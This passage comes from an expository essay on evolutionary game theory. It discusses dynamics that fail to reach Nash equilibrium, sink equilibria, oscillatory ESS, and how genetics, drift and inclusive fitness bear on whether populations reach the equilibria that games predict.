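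An equal mix of A, B and C is still an ESS in this game, because a win adds 1.35 to the payoff from a tie and a loss subtracts only 1. In continuous time, the population would spiral in to this mix and D would vanish. But with separate generations, small deviations from equal thirds grow by about 13 per cent per generation, because the payoffs are the animals' entire fitness and the shares therefore change a lot each generation. If every animal had 10 further offspring regardless of the game, the shares would change less, and populations near equal thirds would spiral in.

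Whether D disappears also depends on what the organisms can inherit. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that D disappears if the population initially includes every possible mixed strategy, because some individuals then play mixtures that do better than D in every population. They also consider organisms that inherit the rule of playing the best reply to the previous generation, instead of a strategy. Even these organisms can fail to drive out a strategy that is never the best reply, because they respond to a population that has already changed.

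### Dominated strategies under other rules

No single strategy dominates Dekel and Scotchmer's strategy D. The replicator equation eliminates strategies that a single other strategy dominates, even with separate generations. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2010) proved in *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Evolutionary Dynamics* that such strategies can survive under many other rules of change.

The first construction starts from Rock-Paper-Scissors with l greater than w. If individuals compare their payoff with that of a randomly chosen strategy and switch when the alternative earns more, the population approaches a cycle around the point where each strategy has a third of the population. The construction then adds a fourth strategy, Twin, which is identical to scissors. Twin and scissors always earn the same, so they gain users equally fast and lose the same proportion of them. Their shares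 therefore become equal, and at some points in the cycle each exceeds a sixth of the population.

The last step is to lower Twin's payoff by a small amount d in every encounter, so that scissors strictly dominates Twin. If d is very small, the population's motion changes only slightly, so the cycle survives and Twin's share still repeatedly rises above a sixth. Whenever scissors does well, Twin does almost as well and attracts players from rock and paper. Under the replicator equation, by contrast, new Twins could come only from existing ones, and the ratio of Twin to scissors would fall at rate d forever.

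The general theorem covers every rule that meets four conditions:

- Small changes in payoffs or shares cause only small changes in the motion.
- Growth rates correlate positively with payoffs whenever the population is changing.
- The population comes to rest only at Nash equilibria.
- If the population is not at a Nash equilibrium and an unused strategy is a best response, some individuals begin to use it.

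Some of these rules lead to the equilibrium of ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors even when l exceeds w, so Hofbauer and Sandholm designed a different three-strategy game for the proof. In their hypnodisk game, the population cycles under all of the rules. The possible population states form a triangle, with two circles drawn around its centre. Inside the small circle, a strategy's payoff rises with its own share, so any rule that follows payoffs pushes the population outwards. Outside the large circle, the payoff falls as the share rises, which pushes the population inwards. Between the circles, the payoffs change gradually from the first pattern to the second. The population therefore enters the ring between the circles, and it never comes to rest because the ring contains no Nash equilibrium.

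The fourth strategy, Twin, is again a twin of the third with a slightly lower payoff. To see why it can't die out, suppose first that the two payoffs are equal. If the population went round the ring without Twin, it would pass through states in which the third strategy is a best response. Twin would be one too, so by the last condition some individuals would adopt it. Twin's share therefore stays above some positive minimum, and it still does if Twin's payoff is lowered by a small enough amount. Numerical examples show that dominated strategies can keep sizeable shares even when their disadvantage is not small.

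The theorem does not apply to the replicator equation, which violates the last two conditions, as an all-Dove population shows. But a rule under which individuals nearly always imitate others, and occasionally choose a strategy by its payoff alone, satisfies all four conditions and can be made arbitrarily close to the replicator equation. Inherited traits are fairly safe from this problem because, apart from mutation, an organism can get them only from a parent that has them. Learned behaviour is vulnerable because an animal may take up a habit that works well at the moment even though another habit would always work better.

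## Could some other rule of change always reach a Nash equilibrium?

Populations that follow the replicator equation, the best-response rule or comparison rules sometimes never settle. Some other rules do lead to a Nash equilibrium in every game, in a weak sense, but they need information that natural selection doesn't use.

### When each species responds only to its own payoffs

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) calls a rule of change uncoupled if the change in each party's strategy depends on everyone's current strategies and that party's own payoffs, but not on the other parties' payoffs. Selection in two interacting species is uncoupled. Suppose a plant can flower early or late, and its pollinator can emerge early or late. Whether early-flowering plants spread depends on how many seeds early and late plants produce with the current pollinators.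 The pollinators' payoffs affect the plants only later, by changing how many pollinators emerge early or late.

Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth uncoupled rule always reaches a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one. One of their examples is a three-player game James Jordan introduced in 1993. In a biological version, three species can each be active by day or by night. An animal of species 1 gains 1 if it is active when species 2 is not, and otherwise gains nothing. Species 2 avoids species 3 in the same way, and species 3 avoids species 1. At the only Nash equilibrium, half of each species is active by day.

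Suppose an uncoupled rule reached the equilibrium of every game of this type, and one payoff changes so that an animal of species 3 gains 1.5 instead of 1 from being active by day when species 1 is active by night. Species 3 then does equally well by day and by night only if 60 per cent of species 1 is active by day, because 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. At the new equilibrium, the share active by day is 60 per cent for species 1 and still 50 per cent for the others, so the rule must leave species 1 unchanged at that point.

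But species 1 has the same payoffs as before. Since the rule is uncoupled, it must also leave species 1 unchanged at 60 per cent in the original game, as long as the other two species are at 50 per cent. The same argument works for any share close to 50 per cent. So if only species 1 moves slightly away from the equilibrium, the rule does not push it back, and the same is true of species 2 and 3.

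Near the equilibrium, this lack of self-correction means the eigenvalues add up to zero. If all small deviations died out at a steady rate, every eigenvalue would have a negative real part and the sum would be negative. Some deviations must therefore grow. Under the replicator equation, the eigenvalues are −1/2 and 1/4 ± i√3/4. A deviation that is the same in all three species shrinks, and any other deviation eventually spirals outwards.

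Hart and Mas-Colell show that this result holds for any collection of games that includes all those with nearly the same payoffs, so it doesn't depend on a coincidence in the payoffs. They also give an example with only two parties, each with two continuous traits. Uncoupled rules can still succeed within special classes of games, such as two-party games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The result concerns several interacting populations. Within a single population everyone has the same payoffs, so requiring rules to be uncoupled doesn't exclude any.

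A coupled rule can easily reach the equilibrium, for example by moving each species straight towards it. But species 1 would then have to respond to a change in species 3's payoffs before species 3 had changed its behaviour, and selection cannot produce that response.

### What counts as convergence

In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) drop the restriction on information. They consider every rule that is continuous, deterministic and memoryless, so that the current state alone determines what happens next. They define convergence using chain recurrence, an idea from the mathematician Charles Conley.

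Suppose a cork floats on a lake with steady currents, and you may nudge it a tiny distance now and then. Its starting place is chain recurrent if you can always bring it back there, however small the permitted nudges are. Places in still water or in an eddy are chain recurrent. Places along a current that runs to the outlet are not, because tiny nudges can't bring the cork back upstream. In a population, a few migrants or mutants could supply the nudges. Conley proved that every path approaches the chain recurrent states, and that some quantity decreases all along the way.

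Milionis and colleagues require the chain recurrent states to be exactly the Nash equilibria. This requirement rules out cycles like those in Rock-Paper-Scissors and populations that keep moving from one equilibrium to another whenever something disturbs them.

### A loop of equilibria

They then describe a game in which no rule meets this requirement. Two populations play it against each other, with the same payoffs for both:

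| Payoff to | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| strategy 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| strategy 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| strategy 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Strategy 1 is always a best response. Strategy 2 is equally good only if the other population contains no 1-players, and strategy 3 only if it contains no 3-players. Six pairs of uniform populations are therefore at a Nash equilibrium: (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 1). Each pair differs from the next, and the last from the first, in only one population. That population can change gradually from one strategy to the other, and every state on the way is also a Nash equilibrium. The equilibria form a closed loop with six straight sides, and the game has no others.

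A rubber sheet shows why this shape causes trouble.

1. The possible states of the two populations form a solid four-dimensional body without holes. One can therefore stretch a sheet across the loop, like a soap film in a wire ring.
2. Now let every point of the sheet move according to the rule. If the loop contains all the chain recurrent states, it draws in the whole body, and after some time the entire sheet lies in a thin tube around the loop.
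3. States on the loop stay on the loop, so the edge of the sheet still runs once around it.
4. A sheet with such an edge can't fit inside the tube unless it has a hole in the middle, and a continuous rule can't tear one.

Milionis and colleagues make this argument precise with the Conley index, which compares the holes in an attractor with those in the space around it. If the whole loop is an attractor, some starting states must end up outside it.

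### How far the theorem reaches

The loop exists only because of ties. For example, when the other population plays only strategy 3, strategies 1 and 2 are both best responses. Games with such extra ties are called degenerate, and almost any small change in the payoffs removes the ties and breaks up the loop. For every two-party game that is not degenerate, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that meets their requirement. The rule selects one equilibrium and moves every population straight towards it, at a speed proportional to how much the parties could still gain by switching.

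The theorem rules out only the strictest kind of convergence, as Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. Even in the game with the loop, every population following the straight-line rule ends at some Nash equilibrium. The rule fails the stricter test because small nudges can carry a population along the loop, away from the selected equilibrium, until it leaves the loop and crosses straight back. The rubber sheet never lies entirely inside the tube, because states near a distant equilibrium take extremely long to leave it.

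Milionis and colleagues also considered approximate equilibria, at which nobody could gain more than a small amount ε by switching (with payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1). In their game these states form a thick ring around the loop. The ring still has its hole when ε is 0.09, and the hole closes before ε reaches 0.12. Since the hole remains when the payoffs change slightly, a game with randomly chosen payoffs has a nonzero chance of being one for which no rule has exactly the approximate equilibria as its chain recurrent states.

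But it is strange to require a rule to make every approximate equilibrium chain recurrent. In a slightly altered version of the game that has no ties, the straight-line rule takes every population to an exact equilibrium, which is also an approximate one. The rule fails only because it doesn't make all the other approximate equilibria chain recurrent.

The theorem doesn't cover rules with randomness or memory either. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that uncoupled players can find a Nash equilibrium if they experiment at random and remember some of the past. If the game has an equilibrium without mixed strategies, they need to remember only the last two rounds. Some animals that learn might meet these conditions, but selection that depends only on current fitness has no such memory.

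The 2003 result on uncoupled rules is therefore the more serious obstacle for biology. It applies to ordinary games with a single equilibrium, and its main assumption holds for selection between species.

### Can a simple rule find an equilibrium?

The straight-line rule requires finding an equilibrium first. Computer scientists know no fast method of doing this for large games, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. The problem is among the hardest in the class PPAD, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in that class, which most experts consider unlikely.

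Biggar and colleagues ask whether a rule whose steps are each fast to compute could reach a Nash equilibrium in every game, even if it took an enormous number of steps. The replicator equation's steps are fast to compute because they need only the strategies' payoffs and their average. The straight-line rule's steps almost certainly aren't, because a fast way to compute its direction would also give a fast way to find the equilibrium. For example, the lines from two starting states usually cross at the equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues found a similar obstacle for a second family of rules, which divide the states into regions around different equilibria.

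They also proved a more general result about rules that have a measure of progress, a quantity that changes in one direction until the population reaches equilibrium. If both the steps and this measure were fast to compute for every game, PPAD would equal a class that most experts believe is smaller. They conjecture that no rule whose steps are fast to compute always reaches a Nash equilibrium unless every problem in PPAD is easy to solve. But they show that a common style of proof, which treats the rule as a black box and only queries its steps, is unlikely to settle the conjecture.

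These results are about how difficulty grows with the size of the game. Small games like Hawk-Dove are easy to solve by hand, so computational difficulty doesn't explain why a population with three or four strategies keeps cycling.

### Sink equilibria

In 2019 Papadimitriou and Piliouras proposed treating whatever the dynamics leads to as the solution of the game, rather than looking for dynamics that reach a Nash equilibrium. This would require finding all the attractors, which is hard even for the replicator equation. As a substitute they suggested sink equilibria, which one can read off a diagram called the preference graph.

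The graph has a node for every combination of pure strategies, and an arrow wherever one party would gain by switching alone. For the three species above, let D stand for day and N for night, so that NDD means that only species 1 is active by night. In DDD and NNN, every species would gain by switching. In each of the other six combinations, exactly one would:

NDD → NND → DND → DNN → DDN → NDN → NDD

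In NDD, for instance, species 2 and 3 are both active by day, so species 2 gains by switching to night. Arrows lead from DDD and NNN into this cycle, and none leads out of it. A sink equilibrium is a set of combinations, like this cycle, in which following the arrows can lead from any combination to any other but never out of the set. A strict Nash equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with only one combination.

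Under the replicator equation, populations that come close to this cycle keep following it. They stay near one combination for a while before moving to the next, and eventually each stop lasts about 1.6 times as long as the one before. At each stop, two of the three species gain 1, for a total of 2, compared with a total of 1.5 at the Nash equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) proved in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* that whenever a sink equilibrium is a single cycle, it is an attractor of the replicator equation, regardless of the size of the gains along the arrows.

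Other sink equilibria do not always have their own attractor. Biggar and Shames showed in 2023 that every attractor of the replicator equation contains a sink equilibrium, and conjectured that each sink equilibrium has its own attractor. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, disproved the conjecture with games that have two sink equilibria but only one attractor.

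The conjecture fails because each arrow shows only one party switching, while in real populations several species change at once. Suppose either of two species would gain by switching alone, and both of the resulting combinations are inside the sink equilibrium. If some members of each species switch, the new forms also meet each other, and that combination may be outside the sink equilibrium. The population can then leave by a route that the arrows don't show. Biggar and Papadimitriou call such a starting point a local source. They also give a condition on the payoffs that rules out local sources in two-party games and guarantees that the sink equilibrium corresponds to an attractor. Games in which one side's gain is the other's loss meet this condition.

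In *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*, Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) studied a family of learning rules that includes the replicator equation. They proved that if a set of states attracts all its neighbours, no profitable switch leads from a pure combination inside the set to one outside it. But they also constructed a game with three parties and two strategies each in which populations drift away from a sink equilibrium, even though none of its pure combinations is a local source. So in general, predicting where populations go requires knowing how large the gains from switching are, as well as which switches are profitable.

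Sink equilibria are at least easy to compute. Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024) show in *Swim till You Sink* that the time needed is nearly proportional to the size of the payoff table. The problem becomes very hard if the game has many players and is given as a compact description of who interacts with whom. Hakim and colleagues then treat a game as a map from starting states to the probabilities of ending in each sink equilibrium.

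The earlier hunting game, in which each partner gets 2 if both use signal A and 1 if both use B, illustrates this if the two partners belong to different species. Its two sink equilibria are AA and BB. From a mismatch, one partner gains 2 by changing to A, and the other gains 1 by changing to B. Hakim and colleagues make the probability of a switch proportional to the gain, so a mismatched pair ends at AA with probability 2/3 and at BB with probability 1/3.

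This approach appeals to biologists because the preference graph requires only the order of the payoffs, which is easier to measure than their exact size. But the graph leaves out a lot. For a single population of Hawks and Doves, it would have just two nodes, with an arrow in each direction, whether the population settled at a quarter Hawks or oscillated forever. A sink equilibrium also doesn't support the best-response claim. At every point in the three-species cycle, one species would do better at the other time of day, even if past selection favoured its current habit because it helped the species avoid another.

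### An ESS that oscillates

In *Oscillatory equilibrium in asymmetric evolutionary games*, Dubey, Chakraborty and Chakraborty (2024) also tried to extend the idea of an ESS from a single state to a whole cycle. They considered two interacting populations with separate generations. When a population has two types, the share x of one type changes each generation by x(1 − x) times the difference in payoff between them. Over a complete cycle these changes add up to zero, so the payoff differences add up to zero when each is multiplied by that generation's x(1 − x), though they need not do so otherwise. This factor is half the chance that two randomly chosen individuals from the population are of different types.

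Dubey and colleagues therefore redefine fitness along a cycle as payoff multiplied by this chance. This definition lets them connect stable cycles to a condition like the one for an ESS, although some of their proofs cover only two types in each population. However, "fitness" no longer means the number of offspring, which is what a biologist in the field would count.

Chakraborty, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Oscillatory evolutionarily stable state and limit cycle in replicator dynamics*, return to ordinary payoffs and to the continuous replicator equation for one population, where a cycle that attracts nearby populations requires at least four strategies. They compare a resident population that follows a cycle with mutants whose mix of strategies may also change over time. The cycle is an oscillatory ESS if the residents earn a higher payoff than nearby mutants, averaged over time. According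 to their theorem, such a cycle attracts all nearby populations, but they also found a cycle that does so without being an oscillatory ESS.

However, the definition can't cover every possible mutant. Suppose the cycle uses every strategy, and consider mutants whose mix always differs from the residents' by the same small amount. Let p be the average state over the cycle, and let x be p plus that amount. The residents' average advantage is then π(p, x) − π(x, x), which is positive for every such mutant only if p is an ESS. But an ESS that uses every strategy attracts every population that contains every strategy, so there would be no cycle.

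The condition can therefore hold only if the mutants' mix changes according to the replicator equation, and Chakraborty and colleagues test their examples against such paths. Even then, one has to exclude mutants that follow the same cycle slightly earlier or later, because they do exactly as well as the residents.

A biologist can identify an ordinary ESS from the payoffs alone, but to identify an oscillatory one they must first work out how the mix of strategies in the population changes over time. This analysis shows that a cycle can resist invasion even though, at any given moment, many of the animals in it would do better with another strategy. Chakraborty and colleagues leave open whether something similar is true of populations that fluctuate chaotically.

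## Do genes and chance block the equilibrium that the game predicts?

Most of the models so far assume that offspring inherit their parent's strategy and that populations are so large that chance effects average out. But sexually reproducing animals get half their genes from each parent and may resemble neither, and every real population is finite. A population can therefore settle in a state where many of its members would do better with another trait, or it can leave an equilibrium by chance.

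### A harmful allele that selection keeps

Most animals are diploid, which means they have two copies of each gene, one from each parent. The versions of a gene are its alleles. An individual with two copies of the same allele is a homozygote, and one with two different alleles is a heterozygote.

The textbook example of heterozygote advantage is sickle-cell disease. A person with one sickle-cell allele has some protection against malaria, while a person with two has severe anaemia. Suppose that, where malaria is common, people with two normal alleles have a fitness of 0.9, heterozygotes 1 and people with two sickle-cell alleles 0.2. If a share q of all alleles are sickle-cell alleles and people mate at random, the average fitness of each allele is:

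- normal: 0.9(1 − q) + q
- sickle-cell: (1 − q) + 0.2q

The two are equal when q = 1/9. The sickle-cell allele spreads when it is rarer than that and declines when it is more common. At the equilibrium, about 79 per cent of offspring have two normal alleles, 20 per cent are heterozygotes and 1.2 per cent have two sickle-cell alleles. Selection, the only force acting here, removes people with two sickle-cell alleles in every generation, but the combination never disappears because a quarter of the children of two heterozygotes have it.

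Mean fitness at this equilibrium is 0.911, the highest that any mixture of the two alleles can give under random mating. Birch notes in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that this holds generally for a single gene if mating is random and each genotype has a constant chance of survival. The allele is common because it protects people against malaria, so the history claim is true. But four people in five are not heterozygotes and would have higher fitness if they were, so the best-response claim is false for them.

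### Why mean fitness can fall with two genes

With two genes, selection may not even maximize mean fitness. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran published a two-gene model in which mean fitness declines and the population settles far from any peak in mean fitness. This can happen because, as Birch explains, offspring inherit new combinations of genes, and a gene that helped a parent may be harmful when combined with different genes.

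Suppose one gene has alleles A and a, and a second gene on the same chromosome has alleles B and b. Animals heterozygous for both genes have a fitness of 1, those heterozygous for neither have 0.9, and those heterozygous for exactly one have 0.8. At first, half the chromosomes are AB and half are ab. Every animal is then heterozygous for both genes or for neither, and mean fitness is 0.95.

However, when an animal makes eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes exchange segments, a process called recombination. If recombination separates these two genes a fifth of the time, animals with one AB and one ab chromosome put Ab or aB into a fifth of their eggs or sperm. Eventually all four kinds of chromosome are equally common, half of all offspring are heterozygous for exactly one gene, and mean fitness is 0.875. This state is asymptotically stable, although mean fitness would be higher (0.9) if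 every chromosome were AB. Selection acts against the animals with a fitness of 0.8, but the fittest animals keep passing on the chromosomes that produce such animals. This is consistent with Fisher's theorem, which covers only the direct effect of selection.

### The case for ignoring genetics

Biologists who use game theory usually leave all this out. They study a trait as if each strategy were a separate allele of one gene in a haploid organism, payoffs were numbers of offspring, and mutation gave every strategy a chance to invade. The biologist Alan Grafen called this assumption the "phenotypic gambit" (a phenotype is an organism's traits, as opposed to its genes). *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* (Grodwohl and Parker, 2023) quotes his wording.

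The geneticist Richard Lewontin objected that such methods find an optimum without showing that a population reaches it, and that a model may match an animal by coincidence. Maynard Smith replied in a 1985 letter that "We are never going to know the detailed genetics of animal behaviour". He thought that if biologists had to wait for the genetics, they would also have to give up explaining how bodies work. His argument shows why the gambit is convenient, but not that it gives correct answers.

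Genes don't always block the equilibrium. Jeremy Van Cleve's review, *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, describes a result by Ilan Eshel and Sabin Lessard for diploid populations with two possible behaviours. If some mixture of a gene's alleles produces the ESS, selection keeps the population there. In the earlier Hawk-Dove game, suppose one homozygote always attacks, the other never does, and heterozygotes attack half the time. The population settles where a quarter of the alleles are the aggressive one. One animal in 16 then always attacks and six in 16 attack half the time, so a quarter of all actions are attacks, as the game predicts.

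The game's prediction also holds for the sex ratio. Eric Charnov and Jim Bull simulated genes that affect the sex of offspring and found that the mix of genotypes changed for about six generations and then stopped. The final mix depended on the starting mix, but the final population always had equal numbers of males and females. Van Cleve points out, however, that the stable ratio can differ if the gene is on a sex chromosome, or in insects whose males develop from unfertilized eggs.

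Field biologists also use "phenotypic gambit" for a narrower assumption, that correlations between traits reflect correlations between the underlying genes. This assumption matters because selection on one trait also changes any trait that shares its genes. *Exploring the genetics of nestling personality traits in a wild passerine bird* tested the assumption in blue tits and found it a good approximation overall. But the correlation between aggression and docility during handling was −0.46 in the birds' behaviour and −0.75 at the genetic level. According to *Age-related changes and selective disappearance shape variation in bold-shy continuum in guppies*, most of the support for the assumption comes from highly heritable traits.

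### The evolutionary streetcar

A more ambitious defence is that genetics can hold a population away from an ESS, but not forever. Bergman, Eshel and Feldman distinguish short-term evolution, in which selection changes the shares of existing alleles, from long-term evolution, in which new alleles also arise. An equilibrium that is stable against changes in the shares of existing alleles may still be open to invasion by a new allele.

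In the sickle-cell example, suppose a mutation produces an allele that gives a fitness of 1 to everyone with at least one copy. Mean fitness is 0.911, so the new allele at first becomes about 10 per cent more common each generation. It eventually replaces both older alleles, and everyone then has the fitness that only heterozygotes had before.

Eshel and Marcus Feldman proved a general version for games. They considered a trait that depends on two genes and calculated how fast a rare new allele grows. Once the allele has spread across the various genetic backgrounds, its growth factor per generation is

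λ = w(y, x)/w(x, x),

where w is fitness, x is the population's average behaviour and y is the average behaviour of animals with the new allele. This is the comparison that a game theorist would make without any genetics.

Suppose every genotype in the Hawk-Dove game attacks at least half the time. The population then cannot reach the equilibrium, where animals attack a quarter of the time, and stops at one half. Each animal there has 10 offspring, the same number as it would have without contests. Carriers of a new mutation that makes them attack 40 per cent of the time have 10.2 offspring on average, so λ is 1.02 and the allele spreads. Further mutations can invade until the population attacks a quarter of the time. In general, if no new allele can invade an equilibrium, the behaviour there is an ESS. Conversely, if a genetic equilibrium is stable in the short term and produces an ESS,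 no new allele can invade it.

In a passage that Birch quotes, Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar. It makes temporary stops that depend on genetic details before it reaches a final stop, which is a Nash equilibrium and depends mainly on selection among phenotypes.

The theorem about new alleles rests on several assumptions, which Van Cleve lists:

- Animals choose between only two behaviours, and fitness is a linear function of the probability of choosing one of them.
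- Opponents meet in random pairs.
- The population is large enough for chance not to matter.
- Each new mutation disappears or reaches an equilibrium before the next one arrives.
- The trait depends on two or more genes, in haploid or diploid organisms.

The last of these excludes little, but the limit of two behaviours is a serious restriction, because in games like Rock-Paper-Scissors an ESS can correspond to an unstable genetic equilibrium. *Genetic versus phenotypic models of selection* (Weissing, 1996) extends part of the theory to nonlinear fitness, more genes and other mating systems. It also argues that game theory is unlikely to identify the stable states of populations in which several types coexist, and that many systems have no long-term stable state. Even where one exists, a series of successful mutations may not lead to it.

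The theory also depends on empirical conditions. Birch stresses that selection must stay the same for long enough, and that mutations must be able to remove the genetic obstacle. Eshel and Feldman expected populations in a newly colonized habitat to be near a short-term equilibrium rather than a long-term one. The helpful sickle-cell mutation may be impossible if the benefit depends on having both normal and sickle haemoglobin. One chromosome could then provide both only if the gene had first been duplicated, but the model holds the number of genes fixed.

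*Elastic, not plastic species* raises a different worry, that obstacles may build up faster than mutations remove them. Suppose females prefer large males, but large bodies overheat, and the alleles that improve cooling have harmful side effects. A new allele that improves cooling without side effects lets bodies grow larger, but the larger bodies overheat in turn, which again favours the harmful cooling alleles. Nobody knows whether obstacles build up or disappear faster in real species. As Grodwohl and Parker report, Eshel admitted that long-term evolution doesn't guarantee that any actual population has reached an ESS.

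### When the players are genes

*Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2012) keeps the genetics but treats each gene, rather than each organism, as a player, with its alleles as strategies. All the genes in an organism receive the same payoff, the organism's fitness, so the game is a coordination game. An allele does well if it works well with the alleles of other genes that it usually occurs with.

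Chastain and colleagues assume weak selection, meaning that all fitness values are close together. Recombination then mixes alleles faster than selection can build up associations between them, so each allele occurs with the alleles of other genes roughly in proportion to how common those alleles are. An allele's success therefore depends on its average fitness across all these combinations, which they call its mixability. In the earlier two-gene example, by contrast, mean fitness fell because recombination broke up a strong association.

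Take two genes in a haploid organism, and let the four combinations have these fitnesses:

| | with B | with b |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| a | 1.00 | 1.01 |

If each of the four alleles has a share of one half, the average fitness is 1.01 for A, 1.005 for a and 1.0075 for the whole population. In the next generation, the share of A is 0.5 × 1.01/1.0075, or about 50.12 per cent.

Computer scientists know this calculation as the multiplicative weights update. A learner who must choose repeatedly among several options gives each one a weight xᵢ, observes its payoff uᵢ, and changes the weight to

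xᵢ(1 + ηuᵢ)/(1 + ηū),

where η is a small learning rate and ū is the average payoff. If an allele's fitness is 1 + ηuᵢ, this is the replicator equation for separate generations. *Making the most of potential* (2021) derives the replicator equation from the learning rule in a different way, by letting η grow without limit.

The example is the earlier two-signal hunting game, with its payoffs of 2 and 1 scaled down to fitness gains of 2 and 1 per cent. As before, if A and B both start out rare, every organism ends up ab with a fitness of 1.01, although AB would give 1.02. *Game changing mutation* (2025) notes that Chastain and colleagues did not prove that the process always converges or that fitness rises throughout. In its own model of sexual reproduction, mean fitness rises until the population approaches a local maximum.

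The all-ab state is a Nash equilibrium between genes. An organism with A instead of a would have a fitness of 1.00, as would one with B instead of b, so neither gene can gain by changing alone. But an organism with both changes would be fitter, so the best-response claim is true of the organisms only if the available alternatives exclude AB. The state also isn't an equilibrium in a contest between organisms, because their fitness here doesn't depend on one another. In the sickle-cell example, too, the two alleles are best responses to the mixture of alleles they meet, but most of the people are not playing a best response.

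### Chance in finite populations

In a finite population, some individuals leave more offspring than others through luck alone, so the shares of the types change at random. Biologists call this genetic drift. The standard model for games is the Moran process. Each step selects one individual to reproduce, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population (García and Traulsen 2025, *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*).

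If a single mutant has a constant fitness r compared with 1 for the residents, the probability that its descendants take over a population of N is

(1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/rᴺ).

A slightly harmful trait can become universal by chance, especially if harmful mutations arise more often than helpful ones. In a population of 100, a mutant that is 1 per cent less fit has a 0.58 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 1 per cent for a mutant with no effect on fitness and 1.6 per cent for one that is 1 per cent fitter. If the harmful mutant takes over, the history claim is false, because selection opposed the trait throughout. In a population of 1,000, the same harmful mutant would take over in about one case in 2.3 million.

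Drift can also undermine an equilibrium when two strategies do equally well. García and Traulsen simulated repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in a population of 20. Some players cooperated at first and then copied their partner's last move, while others always cooperated. When only these two types were present, they earned the same, so their shares drifted. Whenever unconditional cooperators became common, defectors could invade.

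Chance can also help predict which of several equilibria a population will occupy. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there in the long run as mutations become extremely rare. In the hunting game, suppose 30 animals each meet all the others, and the less successful signal disappears within a generation. If all the animals use B, 11 must mutate in the same generation before A does better, while 20 must mutate to make B do better in a population that uses A. If each animal has a 1 per cent chance of mutating, the switch from A to B is about 10¹⁸ times less likely than the switch from B to A, so the population spends nearly all its time at A. But even the switch from B to A takes about 200 trillion generations on average, far longer than life has existed.

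Stochastic stability doesn't always favour the equilibrium with the highest payoff. If a B-signaller caught 1.5 whatever its partner did, signalling A would do better only when more than about three-quarters of the population signalled A. All-B would then be harder to leave than all-A, even though everyone would get 2 at all-A.

A population can move between equilibria faster when selection favors neither strategy in some of the states between them. Levin and Loch-Temzelides (2025), in *Symbiosis emergence and abandonment in nature*, model plants that give carbon to fungi in exchange for nutrients. They assume that plants benefit from the partnership only if enough of them take part, so full participation and complete abandonment are both strict Nash equilibria. Participating and abstaining plants do equally well across a range of states between these equilibria. Selection doesn't reverse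 a mutation within this range, so the population can cross it in several small steps.

In the model, plants repeatedly abandon the partnership and return to it, mostly through these intermediate states. This fits a reconstruction of the history of about 3,000 plant species, in which direct switches between full partnership and none were rare. The fit is qualitative, and the model holds the fungi's behaviour fixed. But it offers an explanation of why plants might give up a partnership that benefits them even if no partner cheats.

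## What do organisms at an equilibrium appear to be maximizing?

At an equilibrium, every trait in use is a best response. Saying that an animal appears to pursue a goal is a stronger claim, because it means the animal feeds, fights and cares for its young as if it had chosen all this behaviour to maximize one quantity. For a sterile worker ant, that quantity can't be her own number of offspring, because she has none and spends her life raising the queen's.

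### Counting relatives

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed a measure called inclusive fitness. It starts with the number of offspring an animal would have if others neither helped nor harmed it. It then adds the effect of the animal's behaviour on each individual's number of offspring, including its own, weighted by that individual's relatedness to the animal. Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely two animals are to share a gene than two random members of the population. It is 1 for identical twins, 1/2 for full siblings and 0 for strangers.

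In *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, Okasha and Martens (2016) apply this to the Prisoner's Dilemma. They assume that haploid organisms meet in pairs, and helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. If a share x of the population helps, a helper's partner is also a helper with probability r + (1 − r)x, while a non-helper's partner is a helper with probability (1 − r)x. The difference is r, however common helping is. Helpers therefore receive rb more than non-helpers on average but lose c by helping, so helping spreads if rb > c, which is Hamilton's rule. In the earlier example, where c = 1 and b = 3, helping disappeared among strangers, but it takes over among siblings because r = 1/2 and so rb = 1.5.

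Now suppose that each animal tries to maximize its own payoff plus r times its partner's. Helping changes this sum by rb − c, whatever the partner does. If rb > c, mutual help is the only Nash equilibrium between two such animals, and it is also what selection produces. The sum includes help that the animal receives, which Hamilton's definition leaves out. But that help depends only on what the partner does, so it doesn't affect the animal's best response.

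### Grafen's links between genes and goals

Alan Grafen's "formal Darwinism" project tries to prove such a match for behaviour in general. Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, sets up two models and connects them. The first describes how gene frequencies change. The second is an optimization programme, which consists of the strategies available to an individual and a quantity to maximize, here inclusive fitness relative to the population average. He proves four links:

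1. If every individual's strategy is optimal, no gene frequency is expected to change and no available mutant would spread.
2. If all individuals do equally well but not as well as they could, no gene frequency is expected to change, but some available mutant would spread.
3. If some individuals do better than others, selection acts, and the expected change in a gene's frequency equals the covariance between carrying the gene and doing well in the programme.
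4. If no gene frequency is expected to change and no available mutant would spread, every individual's strategy is optimal.

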